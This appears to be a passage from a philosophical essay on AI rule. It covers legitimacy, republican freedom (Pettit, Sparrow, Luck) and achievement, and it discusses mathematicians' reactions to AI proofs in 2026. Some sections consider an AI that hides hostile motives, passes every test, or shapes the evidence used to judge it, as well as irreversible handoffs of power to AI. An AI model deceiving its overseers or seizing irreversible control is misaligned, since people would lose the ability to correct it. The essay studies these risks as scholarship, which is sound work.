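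Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, attributes three arguments to Dahl: that the people are no less competent about moral truth than any elite, that an elite that knew the truth wouldn't act on it unless the people controlled that elite, and that only the people can determine who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three even for human rulers, because governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others.

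The first two arguments might not apply to an AI. Bentham's Bulldog points out that evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can train AI systems to be good. If they succeed, the AI could have both the knowledge and the virtue that Dahl thought no one had. His third argument is harder to answer, because people would still have to certify the AI, and the case for AI rule depends on people being rather poor judges.

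The philosopher David Estlund has an objection that applies even if the AI knows best. In a debate with Caplan published by Cato Unbound (2006), he uses the term *expert/boss fallacy* for the inference that someone should rule because they are right about what the law should be. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" Even if Catholics are right about what the laws should be, he argues, that doesn't entitle them to rule everyone else. He thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people, including those who are mistaken, could accept the claim of expertise. Estlund doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would meet this condition. Graduates, for example, might share a bias that nobody has noticed. People could reasonably suspect the same of an AI trained by one company, even if it had no such bias.

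In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy to defend it. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agrees that majorities boss people too, but says that some bosses are legitimate. He still needs to show that majority rule passes a test that expert rule fails.

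Brennan replies that he claims only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. That may justify taking power away from bad voters, but it doesn't show that an AI should have it.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that the democratic objection depends on moral uncertainty. If people were certain what they had most reason to do, that certainty alone would justify doing it. On this view, an AI that people knew to be right would need no further justification to rule. Estlund would disagree, since the Catholics in his example are correct but still have no right to rule.

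A simpler reply is that people could vote to put the AI in charge, so that its authority would come from their consent, not its expertise. This works fairly well in version one, where people can withdraw their consent, but less well in version two, where later generations never get to give it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also warns that the authorization could become unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to resist a judgement that everyone considered superintelligent.

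### Diverse groups, and reasons people can follow

The political theorist Hélène Landemore challenges the assumption that experts decide better than the public. She argues that large, diverse groups can outperform experts because their members approach a problem in different ways. One result she uses, from the social scientist Scott Page, concerns the average of a group's guesses:

(error of the average guess)² = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses

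Suppose a town will need 100 hospital beds, and three residents guess 80, 110 and 125. Their average guess is 105, which has a squared error of 25. That equals the average of the residents' individual squared errors, 375, minus the variance of their guesses, 350. The group does better than an expert who guesses 108, with a squared error of 64, but worse than an AI that guesses 102, with a squared error of 4.

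The formula guarantees that a group does at least as well as its members do on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the group beats every outsider. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Landemore's argument assumes minds of broadly the same kind, and that nobody has shown whether it extends to an AI that thinks in ways no human group can. An AI could also gain from diversity by consulting people or other AI systems. So Landemore's argument is a good reason for an AI ruler to ask people what they know, but a weaker reason to leave people in charge.

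The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must not only make good decisions but also treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. If an AI gave one region fewer organ transplants for reasons nobody could follow, patients there couldn't tell whether the decision was fair. Auditors could compare survival rates across regions, but equal or unequal rates wouldn't show whether the allocation was fair.

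John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that those who use the power must justify it by public reasons, meaning reasons that citizens can follow and could accept. Rost distinguishes two ways an AI could fail to meet this standard. Its reasoning may be *opaque* because people lack the tools to inspect it, which better research could fix, or *incomprehensible* because no human mind could follow it even with full access.

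A defender can reply that finding a good policy is different from justifying it, since someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check the answer. The AI could restrict itself to policies that it can justify in terms people understand, though this would sacrifice some welfare. Rost expects the restriction to remove much of the AI's advantage. How much it removes depends on how many policies are easier to check than to find, and most policies whose effects unfold over decades are not.

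Even a sound justification for a decision might not satisfy everyone. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that people also need to know how the decision was reached and whether whoever made it had the authority to make it. *Lecture I* (2024), on government by algorithms, argues that it is very hard to see how the most powerful AI systems could meet this basic requirement of publicity.

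### Why separate checks would fail together

Rost combines many of these objections into one framework and applies it to a much more modest proposal than the stewardship case. Under this proposal, a superintelligent AI has one limited task, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. The AI tries to do what its mandate requires, people can suspend or replace it, and its mandate must be renewed regularly.

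| Dimension | Test | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens accept its authority for reasons they can follow? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it explain itself, and penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress, though this is contested |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure; needs new theory |
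| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Structural failure; better institutions may help |
| Institutional resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Structural failure; better institutions may help |

A failure is structural if it comes from the gap in ability between humans and the AI, however people build the system. Subsidiarity fails because parliaments would keep giving a successful AI more to do, crises would push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries of its task would be unclear. But independent courts could enforce limits on that mandate. Resilience fails because everyone depends on one system, but using several AI systems that check one another could reduce that risk.

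Rost thinks no institutional design will solve the other two structural failures. Political theory has no account of what it would mean to justify a decision to people who can't follow the reasoning, or for them to contest the decisions of something far more capable than they are.

Central banks today are subject to separate checks. If a bank explains itself badly, legislators with their own economists can still question its governor, and the government can appoint someone else. With an AI, these checks would all depend on people being able to judge its performance. If people can't understand its reasoning, publishing that reasoning doesn't help, legislators can't tell whether its answers are any good, and ministers don't know when to replace it.

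A shared blind spot can make multiple checks much less effective. If three independent checks each miss a bad policy 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if there is also a 50% chance that the policy is beyond everyone's understanding, so that every check misses it, the chance that it gets through rises to 50.4% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.008).

Rost considers the objection that standards taken from democratic theory are bound to count against AI rule, and replies that the standards aren't rigged, because existing institutions fare differently under them. That is fair, but someone who accepts premise 2 may still not care whether an AI meets all six standards. Rost counts a proposal as inadequate if it fails any one of them, though he admits that existing institutions don't fully meet them all either. AI rule could therefore be inadequate by this test and still be better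 than human rule. But even someone who cares only about welfare needs some way of noticing when a ruler is doing harm, and would lose it if the checks failed.

### Finding out whether the AI is benevolent

The systems in the stewardship case are benevolent by stipulation, but people deciding whether to accept an AI ruler would have to find out whether it was benevolent.

Some results of the AI's rule would be easy to check, such as whether fewer children were dying, but it would be harder to know whether human rulers would have done as well over the same period. Leaving a few regions under human rule for comparison would help, but Rost warns that a much more capable AI could anticipate and shape the figures people use to judge it.

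Good results are also weak evidence of good motives if an AI with bad motives would have produced them too. Suppose people start out 80% confident that an AI is benevolent. If an AI with bad motives would also pass every test, they should still be 80% confident after any number of passes. If it would instead have an independent 50% chance of failing each test, five passes in a row should raise their confidence to about 99%.

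Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence before people hand power to AI. He suggests checking how AI systems behave in important situations where they could misbehave, and looking for hidden motives in their internal workings. He also wants them to do well at lower-stakes work first, such as running a company, and says models from different developers might have to agree on a plan. He expects people to know eventually whether they have succeeded in making AI benevolent, partly because a hostile superintelligence would have killed them. But survival wouldn't rule out an AI that was indifferent to people, or a hostile one that was waiting to act against them.

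He also says people should hand over most decisions only once AI systems show "immense cognitive superiority". This makes his other conditions harder to meet, because people are less able to tell whether an AI's judgement is good the further it exceeds their own. In an interview published by Forethought, the research organisation that hosted him, he discusses whether people could recognise an AI that was superhuman at philosophy. One possible solution is for each generation of AI to assess the next, but his interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubts this would work well enough. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, ten assessments would all be right only about 60% of the time.

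So the case for AI rule depends on people being able to verify an AI's motives without being able to follow all its reasoning, and on those motives lasting. To accept version two, people need to be confident of both before they give up the power to reverse the decision. Bentham's Bulldog himself would prefer an early handoff to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, which is much closer to version one.

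## Whether people under a kind ruler are still unfree

Pettit would call people under an AI ruler unfree even if they could verify its motives and be sure that those motives would last. His reason is the same as for the subjects of his oil-rich ruler. Philosophers call his account of freedom republican because it draws on a tradition that goes back to the Roman republic. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never gives an order and the slave comes and goes as he pleases, but on this account the slave is unfree because the master could stop him at any moment.

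### Open doors and doorkeepers

The slave counts as free if freedom means *non-interference*, a view the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous. Berlin compared a person's options to doors, and thought that all of a free person's doors are open, including those she doesn't want to go through. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) objects that open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper can shut them at will, because people then go through only by permission. He defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that no one has such power over you.

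In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving someone about it.

Interference is "arbitrary" in this sense if it depends only on the will of whoever interferes, and nothing forces them to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. It need not be random or unreasonable. Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled". Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, gives the example of a man who wants to drink less, so he hands a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice but doesn't dominate him, because she is acting on his terms. If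 she had imposed the rule herself for the sake of his health, she would be dominating him.

Laws interfere with everyone, but Pettit thinks they need not dominate anyone if citizens share control of them equally. This requires that citizens can choose who governs and contest decisions in the courts, the media and the streets. He offers two rough tests. People pass the *eyeball test* if they can look one another in the eye without reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. A government passes the *tough-luck test* if even those who lose out have reason to think they were just unlucky. If the government builds a prison behind a man's house, for example, he shouldn't have to conclude that the authorities were hostile or indifferent to him.

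### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the owners were kind:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. Anyone who can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, whether or not they ever want to interfere.
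3. A superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily, because it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
4. So people who lived with such an AI would be unfree, however friendly it was.

Sparrow takes step 3 from writers who worry about superintelligence, so the argument doesn't apply to an AI that people could reliably overrule. He concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real prospect should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

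Sparrow argues that even a friendly AI that interfered with people only when this was in their interests would be a dictator, though a benevolent one. People under such a power are free only if they could resist it when it stopped serving their interests.

Sparrow sees some merit in having the AI ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, like a civil service, but thinks that listening is only half of what freedom requires. Citizens must also be able to check a government that has failed to convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing it, and they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

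The remaining way to keep people free would be to build an AI that never wants to act against them. Sparrow says people would still be at the mercy of such an AI, because it could still act against them. They would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to. He questions whether a machine with such limits would count as an agent, and doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. The AI's fixed idea of people's interests might also come to differ from their own.

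This last answer is the least convincing. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts that an internal limit on the powerful party can prevent domination if it is disabling, as a phobia is. An AI might meet that standard if it were as unable to harm people as someone with a phobia of spiders is to pick one up. If the limits meant that the AI wasn't an agent, that would hardly help Sparrow either, because Pettit thinks only agents can dominate. The remaining objections are that such an AI would be hard to build and that its makers might permanently build in the wrong idea of people's interests.

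### Whether a good God would dominate people too

In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) argues that Sparrow's premises imply something many people would reject. He uses Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Such a God is also perfectly good, because he always knows the best action and no irrational influence keeps him from doing it. But he could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could stop him. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should therefore want God not to exist. Even some atheists would reject that conclusion, because they would be glad if God existed.

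Luck considers whether any difference between God and a friendly AI would make the parallel fail. God's goodness doesn't, since Sparrow has already said that benevolence isn't enough. God might take account of people's wishes before acting, but they couldn't depose him if he stopped, and they couldn't look him in the eye as equals. God by nature cannot want to do wrong, yet philosophers still regard him as an agent, so Luck suggests that an AI with similar limits could be one too.

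God's inability to do wrong may help Sparrow more than Luck allows. If an AI could do wrong but chooses not to, then it has a power to mistreat people that God lacks. But God could still overrule people for their own good, and Pettit counts that as domination. So the parallel between God and the AI mostly holds, and a consistent republican probably has to say that God's existence would make people somewhat less free.

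Luck thinks this loss of freedom can be justified. He imagines that people use AI to build technologies that slowly corrupt them, until they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that could never act against their interests would have to let them, while an AI that was able to would stop them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better. He concludes that people should want optimal rather than maximal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have under a ruler who interferes only when it is right to. He compares this with parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that nobody can bring up children well without dominating them to some extent, though Luck admits that this doesn't carry over directly to adults.

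The example shows that domination can be justified, which Sparrow doesn't deny. He accepts that people might in some circumstances have good reason to agree to become an AI's pets. If they gave up some freedom to prevent a massacre, they would still have lost something. Luck's ideal ruler would leave people alone unless interfering was worth the loss of freedom, so it would presumably let them set their own health budget. Luck's argument therefore works better for a guardian that steps in to prevent atrocities than for the AI government in the stewardship case.

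### Whether everyone is dominated anyway

If the mere ability to interfere with people is enough to dominate them, domination may be far too common. A very strong man could overpower most of the people he meets, and a very persuasive one could talk gullible people out of their savings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of cheap domination. If everyone is dominated all the time, domination is a weak objection to AI.

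Groups make the problem worse. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. If one is ready to attack, the slave depends on the goodwill of the other two, and they clearly dominate him. If all three are kind, he still depends on their goodwill, although two of them would now have to change their minds before he was attacked. But everyone is in this position, because enough other people could always join together to overpower them. A people strong enough to control its government is also strong enough to overpower any one citizen, so Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible. The philosopher Niko Kolodny similarly argues that domination, as republicans understand it, is inescapable.

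Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that Simpson confuses groups that exist with groups that might form. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, similarly distinguishes between someone being able to interfere and the possibility that someone with that ability might appear. Strangers in a café don't dominate a customer just because they could attack him if they joined forces. They would dominate him if they were hostile racists who each knew the others would back them up. Pettit adds that citizens have established ways of acting together to control their government, such as elections, but none for persecuting a particular person. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but following those rules doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together.

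This reply works better for strangers in a café than for a whole people, since majorities have often managed to persecute others. But even if it fails, an AI ruler differs from such groups because it already exists, knows what it can do and doesn't need anyone to join it. Many separate AI systems would be more like the strangers, at least until they began to coordinate.

Kolodny thinks people's real objection is to being another person's inferior, and that only individual human beings can stand in that relation. If he is right, nobody in the stewardship case is inferior to the AI systems, however much power those systems have. AI rule might even remove a source of inferiority, since no human official would rank above anyone else. This is awkward for anyone who dislikes the idea of being a pet, because low status seems to be a large part of what they dislike.

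### Whether only the chance of interference matters

Another criticism is that people should care about how likely interference is, and not about who would be able to interfere. The disagreement is easier to see if the chance of interference is split in two:

chance of interference = chance that the ruler turns hostile × chance that a hostile ruler succeeds

Suppose an all-powerful AI has a 0.1% chance of turning hostile, and nothing could stop it if it did. Suppose also that human officials have a 20% chance of turning hostile, but courts and elections would stop them 95% of the time. The chance of interference is then 0.1% under the AI and 1% under the officials (20% × 5%). Someone who cares only about this chance should prefer the AI.

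Lovett and Pettit look at the last factor, which is 100% for the AI and 5% for the officials. They want people to be protected even against a ruler who is very unlikely to turn hostile. Probability still matters to them, because they want this protection to be as reliable as possible in each situation that might arise.

In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) describes people as unfree if they face a risk of arbitrary interference. She argues that, in some circumstances, whether they are unfree depends on what they have good reason to believe about that risk. On a view like hers, people without good evidence that their AI ruler was benevolent might be unfree even if it would never harm them.

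In version two of the stewardship case, we assume there is no chance that the systems turn hostile. Pettit would say people still have grounds for complaint, because the power over them is real whether or not anyone will use it. Kolodny thinks this amounts to worrying about how people would fare in some other possible world.

The example of the kind master can't settle the dispute. Real masters change their minds, sell their slaves, or die and leave them to less kind heirs. Even a reliable master has a legal status that his slave lacks. Pettit quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that slavery is wrong for several reasons, each of which would be enough. Pettit uses this against Kolodny, but it also weakens his own use of the example, because it is hard to tell how much of the objection would be left without the other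 reasons.

### What the two versions look like to a republican

If Pettit is right, the systems in version two dominate people in their private lives as well as in public affairs. People travel, choose their jobs and criticise the government, but only by permission, because the systems could stop them. On his view, they have lost much more than a say over the health budget.

Other republicans might be more lenient. In his earlier work, Frank Lovett held that power doesn't dominate people if publicly known rules reliably constrain it, even if those people had no part in making the rules. By this test, an AI that could act only under published laws might not dominate anyone. But Lovett was willing to say that apartheid wouldn't have been domination either if its officials had strictly followed its rules, and many people would take that as a reason to reject his test.

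Version one looks much better, but a republican will ask why the systems would comply with a vote to take back control. If people could cut off the systems' power supply, or the systems cannot disobey, then people control them. But if the systems would comply only because they are well disposed towards people, then people have the right to take back control only by the systems' permission, and the systems dominate them in version one as well.

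Human control over an AI could also be domination. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a human veto over an AI, usable at any time and for any reason, is a textbook example of arbitrary power. If the AI were the kind of being that ought to be free, republicans would have to object to the veto too. The paper leaves open whether an AI is that kind of being, and whether human sovereignty is good for anything besides protecting people's welfare.

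### Domination without a dominator

People could also lose influence without any single AI taking over, as in the example of the AI assistants whose bargaining ends up setting prices and laws. Pettit thinks social structures can help one agent dominate another but don't dominate anyone themselves. Everyone has to live under some state, for instance, but he denies that this alone is domination, because no agent maintains the worldwide system of states.

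Others think this leaves out too much. In the nineteenth century, American labour republicans complained that workers without land or tools had to find a master. No particular employer had power over someone still looking for work, but the economy ensured that some employer soon would. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke makes a similar point about sexist norms, which limit a woman's life even if she avoids depending on any particular man. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, replies that domination is hard to make sense of without some person, group or thing that dominates. He thinks Gädeke is really describing social hierarchy.

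The same disagreement comes up over software already in use. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that advertising and social media algorithms, and the companies behind them, dominate users who can't hold them to account. In one of his examples, a man shopping for an engagement ring has to hide his browsing so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise. Hamilton also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram's opposing argument that government by algorithm could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own and replace officials who have moods, biases and discretion. Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over the people who run the algorithms, who could otherwise use them to impose their own will.

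The point about wills may hold for a simple formula that ranks loan applications, but it is doubtful for an AI government. An AI government would meet List and Pettit's standard for group agency, which doesn't require consciousness. To dominate people, it must also know that it has the power to interfere with them, and a system able to run a country would surely know this.

If thousands of competing systems had no common plan, each might dominate the people it deals with, and so might its owner, but on Pettit's account nobody would dominate people through the systems' combined effect. People could be as unable to change their society as in version two, but that inability wouldn't count as domination. They could still complain to their government, since Pettit thinks a complaint about injustice can be addressed to a bystander who is able to put things right. By then, though, the government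 might be no more able to do so than anyone else.

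## Whether good outcomes are worth less when people did not bring them about

Suppose AI systems had no power over anyone and did only what people asked. They might still make all the discoveries and write all the best songs, because people would keep asking them to. Most of people's goals would be met, so they would have plenty of what Sen calls agency achievement. Many readers will still feel that this future lacks something, because hardly anyone in it has done anything important.

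### Two worlds with the same results

Two imaginary worlds have the same medicines, theorems and songs, but people produced them in one world and AI systems produced them for people in the other. The inhabitants of both are equally healthy, understand the same things and enjoy the songs equally, and there is no risk in either world that the benefits will stop. If the world where people produced these things is still better, that must be because of how the results came about.

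The test leaves out a lot by design. People who discover something usually understand it better than people who only hear about it, so the test has to assume that the AI systems in the given world are superb teachers. In practice, AI systems would also get many results sooner. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so ending it ten years earlier would save around six million lives. The handmade world would have to be vastly better to justify such a delay.

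A vaccine protects a child just as well whether people or AI developed it, and a sunset is no less beautiful because nobody made it. So good outcomes don't seem to be worth less when people did not bring them about. More plausibly, when people do bring them about, their activity has value in addition to the outcomes.

Art is a partial exception. Listeners can learn from a love song what another person felt, but they might not if a machine wrote the same notes. The philosopher Denis Dutton thought that every artwork is partly a performance, and that a forgery is objectionable because it misrepresents what its maker achieved. If he was right, some songs in the given world are worth less as songs, even though they sound the same as songs written by people.

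### Effort, skill and the achievement gap

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford sets out two conditions for an achievement. The process must be difficult, which for her means that it takes intense effort. The person must also competently cause the result, which requires understanding well enough how their actions bring it about.

If a farmer spends twelve years crossing potato plants and produces a variety that resists blight, he has achieved something. If the wind had blown the right pollen into his field, he would have the same potatoes without having achieved anything. If he had spent the twelve years on a method that did nothing, and the wind had then blown in the right pollen, he would have made the effort but not competently caused the result.

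Bradford thinks achievements are valuable in themselves largely because they exercise the will and reason. This explains why people admire someone who climbs a mountain when they could have taken a cable car. But nobody thinks the farmer should have chosen a slower method to make his work a greater achievement, especially if his neighbours were hungry. Bradford can accept this because achievement is only one good among several. Still, the farmer's case suggests that the extra value of the handmade world counts for least when people badly need the results.

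The people who built the AI in the given world have achieved something difficult, but its discoveries may not be their achievements. On Bradford's account, a cure the AI finds is their achievement only if they competently caused it, and they may have little idea how the AI found it. Similarly, a piano teacher whose pupil becomes a great composer can be proud of the pupil without having written the symphonies. Even if the builders deserved all the credit, there are very few of them, so almost everyone else would have none.

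John Danaher and Sven Nyholm apply Bradford's account to paid work. They use the term *achievement gaps* for cases where workers can no longer achieve something they once could. Scripter explains in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2024) that Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by the value of the output, the worker's part in causing it, how much effort and commitment the worker puts in, and whether the worker acts voluntarily. They argue that automation tends to reduce the first three. One of their examples is an Amazon warehouse worker who collects orders along a route planned by an algorithm and is afraid to depart from it.

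Scripter replies that the argument is ambiguous. If the claim is only that some gaps will appear, new achievements elsewhere may make up for them. The stronger claim, that workers will have fewer chances to achieve things overall, depends on the premise that automation removes more such chances than it creates, and he finds no adequate defence of that premise. He also thinks it is more accurate to say that the warehouse worker lacks autonomy. This is a good reply for workplaces where people and machines still do different things well. It is much weaker in the stewardship case, where AI systems do all the most important work, although Danaher and Nyholm never meant their argument to cover achievement outside paid work.

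### Experience machines and result machines

If welfare is only pleasant experience, achievement can improve a person's life only by being enjoyable. The best-known argument against that view comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in its tank would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. He expected people to refuse to plug in, and thought one reason was that they want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them.

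The philosopher Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84% of his participants turned down Robert Nozick's experience machine. However, people often prefer what they already have, and accepting would mean giving up their present lives. Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the question in a 2010 study, asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could either stay or leave. Of those told that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% chose to stay, compared with 50% of those told they were millionaire artists in Monaco and 46% of those told nothing about their real lives.

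The prison result reveals little, since almost anyone would want to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more informative, because half the students preferred an unreal life to a real and very comfortable one. Weijers also asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine and half in reality, so neither option was more familiar to him. Their answers split almost evenly.

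So attachment to the familiar probably explains much of the usual refusal, but not all of it. If people cared only about experience, far more than half should have chosen the machine for the stranger. Doubts that the machine would work as promised may explain some of the rest.

Even a strong intuition against the experience machine would not count for much against the given world, where the medicines and the friends are real and people know who made what. Nozick's *result machine*, which he discussed in only a few lines, is a closer match because it produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. Nozick found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. This objection is much closer to the complaint about AI, but De Brigard and Weijers asked people about the experience machine, so their studies give little evidence for or against it.

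### What mathematicians gained and lost in 2026

In 2026, mathematicians began to experience what it is like when a machine produces the results. In September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of further results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern, had been open for more than 160 years. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day.

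In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and that all of them now hold without the "if". This gain would be the same if a person had found the proof. Yates, himself a mathematician, also felt a loss, which he compares to waking up to find that a mountain outside the bedroom window has vanished, but a human proof would have caused that loss too.

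Many complaints were about understanding. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying of the hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof should be something people can grasp and share. Brian Conrad, another number theorist, called it outrageous to release a proof one doesn't fully understand. Buzzard reports a smaller example in a post on his blog, *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026). When people found an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) that set a record for rank, a standard measure, they could explain it geometrically. The next two records were given only as equations, and the Fields medallist Peter Scholze said mathematicians hadn't really learned anything from them.

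Several writers conclude that proofs were never the purpose of mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product, so he thinks people are now anxious about the wrong loss. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts Niels Abel, whose original proof mathematicians have largely forgotten, with Évariste Galois, whose ideas transformed algebra.

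If understanding is what matters, the loss may be short-lived. McBurnett reports that within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, a team at Anthropic had cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, and a mathematician in Arizona had directed Claude in drafting a readable 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust. An earlier AI proof, of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is a clearer case. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked it. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, disagrees with Conrad about releasing the proof and writes, "Now the work on RH can begin."

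Explanations don't give mathematicians back their role as provers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect ever again to be "actually needed to prove" a theorem. This is a loss of relevance, even if he understands every new proof perfectly. Buzzard is excited about the future of his field, but he mentions a doctoral student who wondered what the point of it all was after ChatGPT proved, in one attempt, a step the student had been stuck on.

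In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026), Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, describes a loss that he shares with people long dead. He recalls that Archimedes wrote to a colleague that later discoverers would add to his theorems, and he feels that the letter is addressed to people like him. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, said more bluntly that OpenAI had "annihilated" his field of research.

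Thompson acknowledges that some of this grief is about jobs, status and the manners of the companies involved. Those losses would not occur in the given world if it paid and honoured its mathematicians well. But the handmade world would still have something that the given world lacked and that good pay would not replace. Boston Review describes mathematical research as one of the few remaining examples of unalienated labour, which roughly means work in which people can recognise themselves.

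Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that mathematicians seldom had to separate these goods before, because solving problems, building theories and training students used to advance together. Mathematicians could pursue one and expect the others to follow. Now that AI can supply plenty of proofs, he wants the profession to give less prestige to finding them and more to explaining and digesting them.

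This may give mathematicians a role only temporarily, since AI also wrote much of the new exposition. However, anyone who wants to understand a result must still do that work themselves. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand a result is to "make it fit in your brain", well enough to regenerate it from the idea. That takes intense effort and skill, so it can be an achievement by Bradford's standard, even if thousands of people and an AI understood the result earlier. But once an AI has made a result known, nobody can still achieve being the person through whom humanity first learned it.

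It isn't clear whose achievement the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is. Alpöge guided the work but says Claude far outpaced him near the end. Calegari first compared Alpöge to someone who takes a book containing the proof off a library shelf. He then agreed with a critic that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted that he didn't know how to judge the achievement. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided whether to pay.

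Not every mathematician needs the credit. McBurnett quotes Jean-Pierre Serre, who at 100 preferred to talk about the pleasure of watching mathematics move forward, which is equally available whether people or AI make the discoveries.

### Purposes in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme version of the mathematicians' problem: a "solved world" in which technology can do everything that people now do for a practical reason. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose paid work, from deep redundancy, in which leisure loses much of its point too. For example, exercise is unnecessary if a pill keeps people fit, and a parent may wonder whether to read to a child if being read to by a machine would be better for the child.

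Bostrom thinks much of what people value would survive even if machines could do all the work. People could still feel pleasure, contemplate beautiful or interesting things, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Other purposes would remain because of what other people want. A grandmother who wants a jumper that her grandson has knitted himself can't get it from a machine, however well the machine knits. The same is true of traditions, since a family that sent robots to a funeral would not have honoured the dead.

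Games partly support this optimism. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, and people still play, train and admire the human champions. But Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019 and said he could no longer be the best because machines could not be beaten. So achievement can survive in games even if some players lose their reason for playing.

Relationships are safer from AI, because a person can be a good friend without being the world's best at friendship. Local projects are somewhere in between. Neighbours who build a playground together might enjoy it just as much if a machine could have built it overnight, but the children would no longer depend on them for one. People can set themselves difficult goals, but they can't simply decide that others will depend on them. If part of what gave a doctor's life meaning was that patients would otherwise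 have died, no game could replace that, and it would be perverse to preserve diseases so that doctors could feel needed.

### Preferring one's own bad government

Government may be different from medicine. Manuel Quezon, who became president of the Philippines in 1935, said he would prefer a country run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. Many people in independence movements have felt the same. But colonial rulers generally exploited their subjects and treated them as inferiors, so the demand for independence doesn't show how people would respond to a foreign government that was kind and competent.

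Quezon's reason, which people often leave out, was that Filipinos could always change a Filipino government, however bad it was. That is a reason to prefer version one of the stewardship case to version two, but it isn't a reason to think good government is worth less when it comes from outside.

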